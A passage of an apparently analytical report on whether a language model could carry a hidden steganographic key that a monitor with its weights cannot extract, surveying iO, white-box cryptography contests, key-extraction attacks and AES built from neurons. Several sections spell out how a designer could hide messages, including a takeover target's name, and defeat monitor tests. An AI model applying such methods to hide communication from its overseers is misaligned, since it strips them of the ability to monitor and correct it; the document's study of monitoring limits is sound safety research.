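*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) also gives a negative result, which covers every pseudorandom function, including the ones engineers use. It applies to a stronger definition of obfuscation, which lets the attacker have extra information about the program. This could be one bit of the key, encrypted so that only someone with a short program for the function can read it. An attacker with the obfuscated code has such a program and can decrypt the bit. An attacker who can only query the function can collect many of its values but can't compress them into a short program, because they look random.

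The encryption in this argument exists if indistinguishability obfuscation does. This weaker kind of obfuscation hides only which of two equivalent programs the designer started from. The argument does not show how to extract a key from code alone, because the attacker learns the bit from the extra ciphertext, which someone who knew the key had to prepare. A monitor with a copy of the weights has no such ciphertext.

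The danger of releasing code can thus depend on what else the attacker has. Saxena and Wyseur (2008) proved more generally, in *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, that any function nobody can approximately learn from queries has some contrived use in which queries are harmless but the code lets an attacker break the system. This holds under any definition of obfuscation.

### Password checks

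Cryptographers can obfuscate some simple functions. For example, a login program that accepts a single password computes a point function, which outputs 1 on one input and 0 on all others. To hide the password, the program stores only a scrambled version of it, then scrambles each attempt the same way and compares the two.

Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, proved that a scheme of this kind meets a slightly relaxed version of the black-box definition, which allows the simulator more time the more closely it must match the attacker. The proof assumes a very strong one-way permutation, which no efficient attacker can reverse on more than a polynomial number of its 2ⁿ inputs. Wee shows that a similar assumption is necessary, because nobody could obfuscate point functions if an algorithm could decide noticeably faster than exhaustive search whether a circuit can ever output 1.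 Wee doesn't argue that the assumption used in the proof is reasonable.

An attacker who reads the obfuscated program can do little better than try likely passwords one after another. That is hopeless against a random 128-bit password, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in about two and a half days.

The locker in Barak and colleagues' counterexample is a point function that outputs a string instead of a 1. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* uses obfuscated functions of this kind as "digital lockers", which encrypt a message under a password even if the password is far from random. One can therefore hide a locker by itself, but it becomes unsafe when the attacker also has the tester.

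A designer could put a steganographic key in a digital locker inside the weights and supply the password in the prompt. A monitor with only the weights would have to guess the password, but a monitor that also had the prompt could rerun the model and read the key once it is unlocked. To keep the key hidden during use, the designer would have to obfuscate the program that encrypts or hides the messages, which is much more complicated than a password check.

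## An obfuscated encryption program whose key stays hidden from its reader

In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to publish an encryption program that contains its secret key but lets users only encrypt messages, not decrypt them. *Program Obfuscation II*, a set of course notes on the construction, suggests that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, may have had the same idea of scrambling a secret-key encryption program and publishing the result as the public key. A language model that contained such a program would use the key for every hidden message, but a monitor with all the weights couldn't find the key.

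### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Sahai and Waters relied on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which Barak and colleagues proposed in the same paper that proved black-box obfuscation impossible. The obfuscator takes a circuit C and returns a circuit iO(C) that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on all inputs, then for every efficient distinguisher D

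| Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1] | is negligible

For example, one circuit might compute x² − 1 and the other (x − 1)(x + 1). After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the designer started from.

The definition of iO doesn't mention keys. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could meet it by finding and returning the smallest circuit with the right behaviour. That circuit would carry no trace of the original, but the key might still be readable in it. Functions whose keys leak from every program that computes them are therefore no obstacle to iO, because the definition allows the obfuscated program to leak the key too.

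Still, no other method hides more than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suppose an obfuscator O′ hides the first bit of a program's key. O′ makes programs larger, so the designer pads the original circuit C with idle gates until it is as large as O′(C), and then applies iO. The padded circuit and O′(C) have the same size and behaviour, so nobody can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart. An attacker who could read the bit from iO(padded C) could therefore also read it from iO(O′(C)). But anyone who has O′(C) can apply iO to it, so this attacker could recover the bit that O′ is supposed to hide. The same argument works for a whole key. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum with proving that, for efficient obfuscators, iO and "best-possible" obfuscation are equivalent.

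### A function with one value missing

To hide a key with iO, the designer needs a second program that behaves the same way but lacks an essential part of the key. A puncturable pseudorandom function makes this possible. Anyone who holds the key K can choose an input x\* and compute a punctured key K{x\*}, which gives the right value of F_K on every input except x\*. The missing value F_K(x\*) looks like a random string to someone who has only the punctured key.

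The standard construction is a tree of pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient observer can tell from a random one. The key K is the seed at the top of the tree. The generator stretches K to twice its length. The left half becomes the seed for inputs that start with 0, and the right half becomes the seed for inputs that start with 1. The process repeats for each remaining bit of the input, and the final seed is the function's value.

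If inputs have three bits, a key punctured at 101 consists of the seeds for 0, 11 and 100. The seed for 0 gives the values for 000, 001, 010 and 011, the seed for 11 gives those for 110 and 111, and the seed for 100 gives the value for 100. Computing the value for 101 would take a seed from higher up its path, and nobody can run the generator backwards to get one. For inputs of 256 bits, a punctured key contains 256 seeds, which take up four kilobytes if each has 128 bits.

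### The encryption program

A pseudorandom function F with a secret key K gives a simple way to encrypt. To send a message m, the sender picks a random string r and sends the ciphertext (r, F_K(r) XOR m). The receiver uses K to compute F_K(r), then XORs it with the second part to recover m. A designer might try to obfuscate a program that takes m and r and returns this ciphertext.

Suppose a program takes a random value r and a message m, and outputs r together with F_K(r) XOR m, where F_K is a function with secret key K. Obfuscating this program would not keep messages secret from someone who has it, however good the obfuscation. The ciphertext includes r, so a reader can run the program on r and a message of all zeros to get F_K(r), then XOR that with the rest of the ciphertext to recover m. The program can therefore be used to decode as well as encode, like the weights of a sender that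 uses secret-key steganography.

Sahai and Waters added a pseudorandom generator PRG that doubles the length of its input. With a 128-bit r and a 256-bit message m, their program does the following:

1. Compute t = PRG(r), which has 256 bits.
2. Output t and F_K(t) XOR m.

A receiver with K decrypts as before, by computing F_K(t) and XORing it with the second part. But someone who has only the program would need an r that produces t, and the ciphertext doesn't include r. Finding r would require inverting the generator.

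### Why the program does not help its reader

Imagine an attacker who has the obfuscated program and a ciphertext (t\*, c\*) of a message m\* that the attacker chose. The proof in *Program Obfuscation II* changes what the attacker sees in four steps and shows that no efficient attacker would notice any of the changes:

1. The program gets the punctured key K{t\*} instead of K, with the missing value F_K(t\*) stored separately. It behaves exactly as before, so iO hides the change.
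2. A random 256-bit string replaces t\*, both in the ciphertext and in the program. The original t\* was PRG(r\*), and r\* appears nowhere else, so an attacker who noticed would have distinguished the generator's output from random bits.
3. The program loses the stored value F_K(t\*). The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that it can produce the random t\* at all is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The program almost certainly never needs the missing value. Its behaviour is again unchanged, and iO hides the deletion.
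4. Random bits replace F_K(t\*) in the ciphertext. The attacker's program now contains only the punctured key, and to anyone with that key the missing value looks random anyway.

A message XORed with random bits is itself random, so the final ciphertext contains no information about m\*. If an attacker could learn something about m\* from the real ciphertext, that attacker would have noticed one of the four changes. (The designer has to pad the original program so that all the versions have the same size, because iO makes no promise about programs of different sizes.)

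The proof also rules out key extraction, since an attacker with K could decrypt. The published program contains K, but it is secure because no efficient reader can distinguish it from a program that lacks the one value needed to decrypt the ciphertext.

### Hiding the ciphertexts in ordinary text

After the fourth change, both parts of the ciphertext are random strings, but the program still has the punctured key. The designer can now put K back. The generator almost certainly can't produce t\*, so the two programs behave identically, and iO hides this change too. The attacker ends up with the original program and 512 random bits. Adding up the five changes gives

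Adv(attacker) ≤ 3 × Adv(iO) + Adv(PRG) + Adv(punctured F) + 2 × 2⁻¹²⁸

where each term on the right, except the last, is the best efficient attacker's advantage against that ingredient.

The ciphertexts therefore look like random bits even to someone who has the program. Von Ahn and Hopper's public-key steganography needs this property, and the obfuscated program serves as the public key. Neither their paper nor the course notes combine the two results, but together they imply that a model could hide these ciphertexts in ordinary text without a monitor noticing, even if the monitor had the program. The bound grows in proportion to the number of ciphertexts. At one bit per block, a 32-character payload takes up 512 blocks of text.

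Ordinary public-key encryption would be a more practical choice, since it gives the same protection with a tiny fraction of the computation and leaves no decryption key in the sender's weights. But the construction shows that, if iO exists, a model can compute with a key that a monitor with access to its weights cannot find.

### Whether key extraction is an obfuscation problem

Some process puts the key into the model's weights, whether an engineer does it by hand or it happens in training. Call this process T, so that a key K leads to the weights T(K). T does the job of an obfuscator, because it turns a program that contains K into a different program with the same behaviour. Extracting the key is hard exactly when, for a random K, every efficient algorithm A has a negligible chance of finding it:

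Pr[A(T(K)) = K] is negligible

This nearly restates the problem, but it means the answer depends on T as well as on the cipher. No T hides the key in the unobfuscatable functions of Barak and colleagues, while iO hides the key in Sahai and Waters's program. For AES, nobody has a proof either way, but if any efficient T hides the key, then iO applied to a padded program also hides it.

Nothing guarantees that an arbitrary set of weights hides a key. An iO algorithm picks secret random values and arranges them in a precise structure, and the security proof depends on every part of that structure. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, with no direct pressure to make the weights hard to analyse. The resulting weights may be complicated without being hard to analyse. Similarly, RSA-896 was hard to factor because somebody built it from two large primes, whereas half of all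 270-digit numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor. Trained networks also make mistakes, and iO's guarantee doesn't apply to two programs that disagree on even a single input.

A monitor that has the weights can still run an obfuscated decoder, so the designer can only limit what the decoder reveals. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes obfuscation as a way to let someone do "some things" with a secret key "in some circumstances" but nothing else. An obfuscated receiver might internally decode the sentence hidden in a summary and output only an action, such as approving an invoice. The monitor could still feed it past summaries and see which ones lead to an approval, but it would never see the decoded sentence.

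A monitor that wants to know whether the model hides messages is in a better position. iO hides the differences between programs that behave identically, but a model that hides messages behaves differently from one that ignores them. iO also doesn't disguise an obfuscated program as something else. An encrypted file is unreadable, but anyone can see that it is probably encrypted. Similarly, a monitor might find a large block of numbers in the model that looks nothing like the rest of the weights. Even if it couldn't extract the key, it would have good reason to take the model out of service. To avoid this, the designer would have to make the weights look like those of a normally trained model, which iO doesn't do.

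Sahai and Waters's proof rules out a monitor decoding a given message if it has only the program and the ciphertext. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that also knows what went into the program.

### When the monitor knows the program's input

*Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) describes the technique as "hiding the code, not the data". Sahai and Waters's program takes the message as an ordinary input, so a monitor can look for the unencrypted message in the activations, as it can with any public-key sender.

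A monitor that knows r can also recover the payload. It runs the program on r and a message of all zeros, gets F_K(t), and XORs it with the ciphertext. The same attack broke the simpler program, but here the monitor has to get r from somewhere other than the ciphertext. A monitor that has logged the sources of the model's random bits, and knows how the model turns them into r, can decode any message without guessing it first.

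A more ambitious designer could obfuscate the whole computation, from the prompt to the choice of words, so that the message and r never appear outside the obfuscated program. The monitor could still recompute every number in the network if it had the full input. But in the main approaches to iO, the program uses fully homomorphic encryption to calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them, so the intermediate values would be unreadable to the monitor.

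The monitor could then edit the prompt. If it deletes the name of a takeover target and the model's wording changes, the name may have been part of the payload. The designer could defeat this test by using another hidden key to compute the random bits from the entire prompt, so that any edit, even to a comma, would change the ciphertext. *Program Obfuscation II* uses this technique to supply randomness to a different obfuscated program. It also shows that designs secure under black-box obfuscation can need extra components before anyone can prove them secure under iO, so the designer couldn't assume that the payload would stay hidden.

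### Hard to interpret is not the same as hard to break

Some results suggest that neural networks are hard to analyse even when nobody has obfuscated them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to answer questions about multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. Language models contain such networks as components. In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons that produces some behaviour.

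One problem Adolfi and colleagues study is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. They show that this is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Many related problems are also hard to solve even approximately, and some belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

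A designer can't rely on NP-hardness to protect a key. NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm works for every network, unless all NP problems have efficient algorithms. An efficient algorithm could still work on nearly all the networks anyone will ever train, including the one with the key. Cryptographers need a stronger guarantee, that an attacker fails for almost every random key. An efficient algorithm for all NP problems would find embedded keys whenever the monitor can quickly check a guess, but the lack of such an algorithm doesn't make any particular key safe.

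Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers know little about which networks are typical. They also argue that experiments support its relevance, because existing methods often find conflicting circuits or circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. But this evidence covers only the methods tried so far, and better ones may exist.

The monitor's question may also be easier than the ones Adolfi and colleagues prove hard, because the monitor doesn't need the smallest possible circuit. An explanation with a thousand unnecessary neurons is good enough if it contains the key. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some less demanding problems have efficient algorithms. One is to find a circuit that may include unnecessary neurons but has at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal destroys the behaviour. For a single input, a monitor could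 remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The last neuron removed is a breaking point of the circuit as it was just before that removal. With a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs of the network.

In the company's model, such a search could lead the monitor to neurons that determine whether one particular summary says "the team fixed" or "engineers repaired", but the same neurons might have no effect on the next summary. Questions about a network's behaviour can be harder to answer for all inputs than for a few known ones, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why circuits that look right on test examples often fail on other inputs.

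### The assumptions behind iO

Sahai and Waters's proof takes iO for granted. Garg and colleagues had proposed the first candidate for all circuits in 2013, but for years every construction rested on heuristics or on newly invented assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, were the first to build iO from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. There are four of them:

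- **SXDH:** a version of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds in two mathematical groups linked by a "pairing", an operation that combines an element of each. In practice, these groups come from elliptic curves.
- **Learning with errors (LWE):** it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations if every equation contains a small random error.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN):** it is hard to solve such a system if most of the equations are exactly right but a small fraction contain arbitrary errors. The construction uses a version with numbers instead of single bits.
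- **A simple pseudorandom generator:** there is a generator whose output is substantially longer than its input, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers with far more than polynomial time. Lin (2021), in a talk also titled *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, reduced them to three. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, lists a later construction that Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan built from pairings and variants of LPN.

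A large quantum computer would break the pairing assumption. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December may also matter here if they affect elliptic curves, on which pairings are based. Nobody outside the briefings can yet say whether the problem extends to pairings. The lattice assumptions look safer. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate set of AI-discovered results, including a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that they don't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, the kind that ordinary LWE uses. (Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.)

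Several groups have tried to build iO from lattices alone so that it would withstand quantum computers. According to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025), all the current candidates need new assumptions, many of which have already been broken. The paper shows that, given LWE, a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions would be enough to obfuscate any program. A steganographic sender's key is usually the key of a pseudorandom function, so a designer who wanted a general tool for hiding such keys would have to solve the whole problem of post-quantum iO. Hiding the key of one carefully chosen function might be easier.

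### What iO costs to run

Buterin estimates that the most rigorous obfuscation schemes have a running time above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level in bits, usually 100 or 120. For λ = 100, that is 10²⁰ before any constant factors. He says the full running time of one of these schemes would exceed the lifetime of the universe. Obfuscation also makes programs much larger. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes an early family of schemes in which a program of size s grew to about s^10.92, which a later improvement cut to s⁵. Even then, a program with a thousand parts would grow to around 10¹⁵.

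*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) is the best-known attempt to make iO practical. Many schemes build iO from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one computation on encrypted data and nothing else. They do this by running the encryption procedure inside itself once for every input bit. *Diamond iO* replaces this nesting with matrix multiplications and estimates that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. But the conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time, and nearly all the rest is spent on the functional encryption itself. Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical".

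Diamond iO also relies on stronger assumptions to achieve its speed. One, called all-product LWE, is new, and another, evasive LWE, belongs to a family that researchers have attacked successfully in several forms. Suegami argues in a talk that extra rounding or a different pseudorandom function would prevent the attacks known at the time.

Suegami's group, Machina iO at the Ethereum Foundation, has also produced some of the few measurements in the field. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, an article about the project, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a short table could replace it. The code was incomplete when Suegami described it in July 2025. It encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, its pseudorandom function had no security proof, and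 its security settings may have been too optimistic.

PSE's plan for 2026, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter. Sahai and Waters's program takes 384 input bits, 256 for the message and 128 for r. Obfuscating a language model, with its billions of weights, would be far harder.

Other researchers have given up on proofs to gain speed. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit and then repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for different ones that do the same thing. Its security doesn't reduce to any well-known mathematical problem. Its designers hope to make it trustworthy through repeated attacks and repairs, as cryptographers did with hash functions, and to use AI to compress three decades of that work into a few years. Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet" and points to the many earlier attempts at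 white-box cryptography that failed.

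## Key-extraction contests for AES and ECDSA programs

Companies have been hiding keys in software for more than twenty years without iO. A streaming app has to decrypt films on the customer's device, and a payment app may have to run on a phone with malware. Such programs rely on white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide the key from an attacker who can stop the program at any step and read or change every value in memory. No practical white-box design for a standard cipher has a security proof. The evidence about their security comes from attacks, many of them in the WhibOx contests, in which designers publish programs with hidden keys and anyone may try to extract them.

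### Tables with the key built in

Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) started the field with a design for AES. They noted that an ordinary encryption program holds the key in memory at some point, where malicious software can find it because keys look more random than most data. Their program uses lookup tables with the key built in, so it never writes out the key.

AES-128 encrypts a block of 16 bytes with a key of 16 bytes. It first XORs each byte x of the block with a key byte k, then looks up the result in a fixed public table S. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a designer can merge the two steps into one table that lists S(x ⊕ k) for every x, where ⊕ stands for XOR. An attacker could recognise k from this table by computing the tables for all 256 key bytes and comparing. The designer therefore scrambles the output with a secret rearrangement g, which the next table undoes before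 it does its own work. The program stores

T(x) = g(S(x ⊕ k))

If g is a random rearrangement of all 256 values, T alone contains no information about k, because for any other key byte, some other g gives the same table.

Several tables together do contain information about the key, however. In 2004, cryptographers published an attack on the AES design that extracts the whole key in at most about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) steps. Later designs were also broken, but each attack required a detailed understanding of how the tables worked. Companies responded by keeping their designs secret.

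### Differential computation analysis

Secrecy became much less useful when Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017), in *White-Box Cryptography*, described an attack that requires neither knowledge of the tables nor costly reverse engineering. Differential computation analysis (DCA) adapts a method that extracts keys from chips by measuring their power consumption. Against AES, it works as follows:

1. Run the program on many random blocks and record every value it computes. The record of one run is a trace.
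2. Choose one of the 16 key bytes and guess its value k.
3. For each run, use the known input byte x to predict one bit of S(x ⊕ k).
4. Calculate how strongly the predicted bit correlates with the recorded values at each position in the traces.
5. Repeat this for all 256 guesses and keep the one with the highest correlation at any position.

The right guess predicts a bit that the program computes in scrambled form, while a wrong guess predicts a bit almost unrelated to the program's values, because S is highly irregular. Scrambling often leaves some correlation, since designers can scramble only a few bits at a time without making the tables enormous. If g randomly rearranges the 16 possible values of four bits, a given bit of the scrambled value is uncorrelated with a given original bit only 38% of the time. Otherwise, the correlation is at least 1/4, positive or negative.

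With 1,000 runs, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The largest among a million positions and 256 guesses would be about 0.19, so a real correlation of 0.25 would stand out.

The attack is fast because it tests each key byte separately. Every bit of AES output depends on the whole key, so someone who sees only the output has to guess all 16 bytes correctly at once, from 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possible keys. But a trace includes the values right after the first lookup, and each of these depends on only one key byte. The attacker therefore needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

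### Fault analysis and masking

An attacker can also change a value while the program runs and study the faulty output. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) describes how this works for AES. The attacker flips bits near the end of the computation, compares the faulty outputs with the correct one to find the last-round key, and calculates the original key from it. Finding 12 of the last-round key's 16 bytes is enough, because a computer can try all 2³² possibilities for the other four. A designer can make the program compute everything twice and withhold the output if the results differ, but an attacker may be able to find the second computation and remove it.

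The main defence against DCA is masking, which splits each sensitive bit x into n shares:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

Masking splits a value x into n shares, any n − 1 of which look random, so no single position in the trace correlates with x. Masking needs fresh random bits, but Bos and Michiels point out that the attacker can disable the program's source of randomness. The program therefore has to compute pseudorandom bits from its input.

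Linear decoding analysis defeats this kind of masking. For each key guess, the attacker checks whether some fixed set of recorded values always XORs to the predicted bit. The attacker does this by solving a system of linear equations, which usually has a solution only for the right guess. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that the computation per guess grows as w^2.8, where w is the number of recorded values, however many shares there are.

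Designers can prevent this attack with non-linear masking, such as x = ab ⊕ c, where a and b are random bits. But ab is 0 three-quarters of the time, and c then equals x. An attacker can easily find the resulting correlation of 1/2 with DCA. The strongest designs therefore combine linear and non-linear masking and shuffle the order of operations.

### The AES contests

| Contest | Hidden key | Entries | Longest survival | Unbroken at the close |
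|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | 28 days | 0 |
| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | 51 days | 3 |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 35 hours | 0 |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | almost 5 days | 0 |

In WhibOx (2017), designers submitted the source code of AES programs with keys of their choice, and attackers could download each program as soon as it arrived. The compiled program could take up at most 20 megabytes and run for at most a second on average. An entry that survived n days earned n(n + 1)/2 points, and an attacker who broke it earned its current score. Neither side had to explain its methods.

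Contestants broke most entries within a day, but many of the entries were weak. *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, by Alpírez Bock and Treff, reports that 37 were unprotected AES programs. Automated DCA broke those and 13 others, and automated fault analysis broke another 14. One entry withstood both, but a version of DCA that combines two positions in the trace broke it in 16 hours. A contestant had broken the entry in 78 minutes. Automated attacks were less effective against the best designs. In Treff's earlier tests, 12 of the 13 entries that had lasted at least a day withstood every attack.

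Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg submitted the entry that lasted 28 days. Only one team broke it, and *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) explains how. The program simulated a machine with 15 megabytes of instructions and ran 4,096 AES computations in parallel, three with the real key and the rest with fake keys. The team translated one of the real computations into a circuit of about 600,000 logic gates. They then ran the circuit many times and removed gates that never changed, duplicated other gates, or could be flipped without affecting the result. About 280,000 gates remained.

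Mapping the connections between these gates showed clusters that matched lookups in S. For one cluster with 34 outgoing values, the team recorded 50 runs and applied linear decoding. This gave 50 equations with 35 unknowns for each output bit, so a wrong guess at the key byte would fit one bit by chance only about once in 33,000 tries, and the team found that only the right byte fitted.

WhibOx (2019) rewarded smaller and faster programs, and gave attackers bonus points for decrypting a random ciphertext even if they couldn't find the key. Three entries, all by Biryukov and Udovenko, were still unbroken when the contest closed. They combined linear and non-linear masking with shuffling and further obfuscation. Attackers broke them days or weeks later, after they had survived 30, 50 and 51 days. Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke all three by tracing which values the program computed from which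 others. This let them locate the shares, so they didn't have to try huge numbers of combinations.

According to the organisers' 2019 slides, nobody earned the decryption bonus without first breaking the program completely. For these programs, extracting the key was the practical way to get a decryption program.

### The ECDSA contests

The next two contests used ECDSA, a method for signing messages with a private key. A steganographic sender would need a key of this kind if its receiver accepted only signed messages. To sign a message with hash e, the program picks a secret number k, computes a number r from it, and outputs r together with

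s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n

where d is the private key and n is a public prime. Anyone who learns k can calculate d. Using the same k for two different messages also reveals d.

WhibOx (2021) required programs to give the same signature every time for the same message, so they had to compute k from the message. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, brought together the attackers who broke the most entries and the designers of the two top-scoring ones. The attackers looked for methods they could automate:

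- Recording the program's calls to a mathematics library broke 32% of the entries.
- Searching for different messages with the same k broke 60%.
- Exploiting predictable patterns in k broke 72%.
- Introducing faults broke 75%.

Thirty entries handled k or d openly. Among the other 67, recording library calls broke only 1%, but faults still broke 69%.

In the fault attack, the attacker signs the same message twice and disturbs the calculation of r the second time, which gives a faulty signature (r′, s′). The program uses the same k both times, so subtracting the two equations gives

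s − s′ = k⁻¹d(r − r′) mod n

The attacker knows everything here except k/d, so they can calculate α = k/d = (r − r′)/(s − s′). The private key is then d = e/(αs − r). In a toy example with n = 23 and e = 10, the correct signature is (3, 20) and the faulty one is (4, 3). Modulo 23, α = −1/17 = 4 and d = 10/(80 − 3) = 10/8 = 7.

The attackers avoided DCA because full traces would have been too large. Recording a single 64-bit register throughout a three-second run on a 3 GHz machine takes about 72 gigabytes.

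The top two entries lasted 33 and 35 hours. Their designers write that someone who knows the design and has reverse-engineered the program can easily break either one. Even these entries therefore lasted as long as they did only because their designs were secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, another report on the contest, proposes masking the sensitive values to make fault attacks harder.

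WhibOx (2024) dropped the requirement that signatures be repeatable. Entries lasted longer, but attackers still broke all of them. The two best design teams, from the security company IDEMIA and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, broke each other's programs. The German team did so under the name "kerckhoffs".

### AI agents as attackers

The latest contest was in 2024, so the results don't show how well white-box programs withstand current AI agents. Other tests suggest that reverse engineering, the slow part of breaking the best entries, is becoming easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered the hidden flag from 59% of a set of compiled cryptographic programs, with three attempts at each. Elastic, a software company, tested Claude Opus 4.6 against Tigress, the obfuscation tool that the 2021 winners used. The company concluded that AI models can defeat various levels of obfuscation,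 but that heavy obfuscation greatly increases the time and cost.

Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three AI agents on 24 reverse-engineering tasks and found weaknesses that designers could exploit, such as trusting misleading observations too much and tending to stick to a plan. After a customer declared obfuscation obsolete, Quarkslab, a security company, gave agents increasingly protected programs. It concluded that the customer was wrong, but "not entirely wrong".

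AI can also help with the statistical part. Gagnerot (2026) used AI to attack a chip that ran AES with masking and shuffling (*Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI*). Measurements of a chip are noisy, unlike traces of a program, which are exact.

The WhibOx attackers didn't need a weakness in AES itself, because they could watch the programs run. Anthropic reported that Claude had found a better attack on a weakened version of the cipher. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but works on only seven of AES-128's ten rounds.

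### From programs to weights

A monitor with a model's weights can use the same methods, since it can also record and change every value the model computes. Neural networks can compute AES, so the company's model could use it to decide which wordings encode a 1. If the monitor knew what input the model gives the cipher, it could apply DCA to the activations.

For example, a network with 32 layers of 4,096 activations has 131,072 values to check for each token. Testing all eight bits of S(x ⊕ k) for each of the 4,096 guesses means calculating about 4.3 billion correlations. If the monitor uses 10,000 runs, and the activations are otherwise unrelated to the predicted bits, a correlation above 0.07 would almost never occur by chance, so the monitor could detect the right guess even from a weak correlation.

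If the signal is too spread out to appear in any single activation, the monitor could train a probe for each guess to test whether a weighted sum of activations reproduces the predicted bit. This resembles linear decoding, which takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per key byte according to Goubin, Rivain and Wang's formula. That is less than a millionth of the computation needed to train a model with seven billion weights.

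But the contestants knew much more than a monitor would. They knew that each program contained a key, which cipher it used and what its inputs meant, and they could check whether a key was correct. The monitor may not know any of this. If it searches for AES and finds nothing, the model could still be using another function. A rule that the model learned in training might have no known table S, and the monitor then couldn't predict the bit in step 3. DCA also needs only 4,096 guesses because AES combines the key with the input one byte at a time. If a function mixes in the whole key at once, the monitor might not be able to guess each byte separately.

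A designer also has far more room in a language model. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, 700 times the limit for a contest program. The designer could use the space for more fake computations and more shares. The time needed for simple DCA grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but the time needed for an attack that has to combine n positions grows as the nth power of the length. But there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce masking or fake keys, so a key that nobody deliberately hid may lack the defences that made the best entries hard to break.

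For some commercial uses, a few days of protection may be enough. Alpírez Bock and Treff suggest that a company can replace its program with a differently designed one before anyone breaks it. This works less well for steganography, because the monitor can keep the old weights and summaries, and can still decode the summaries if it extracts the key a year later.

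## AES built as a neural network, and how its key was recovered

A designer can write AES directly into the weights of a neural network, without any training. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, then recovered the full 128-bit key by sending in inputs and reading the outputs, without looking at the weights or any value inside the network. This attack would be infeasible against an ordinary AES program, but it works here because a neural network accepts any numbers as inputs, whereas AES defines an output only for zeros and ones.

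### Building AES from neurons

Each neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. The last step is the ReLU function:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Two of these neurons can compute the XOR of an input bit x and a key bit k:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

If the bits are equal, both terms are 0. If they differ, one term is 1 and the other is 0.

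Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, worked on the paper and presented it in a talk with the same title. The slides, by Shamir, Gerault and colleagues, explain how to build any function of a few bits in this way. The basic component is a corner function, which gives 1 for a single combination of input bits and 0 for all others. It takes only one neuron. For the combination 101, the neuron computes

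ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The designer adds up the corner functions for several combinations to get a function that is 1 for each of them. In AES's table S, each of the eight output bits is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible input bytes. Each output bit therefore takes 128 neurons, and the whole table takes 1,024.

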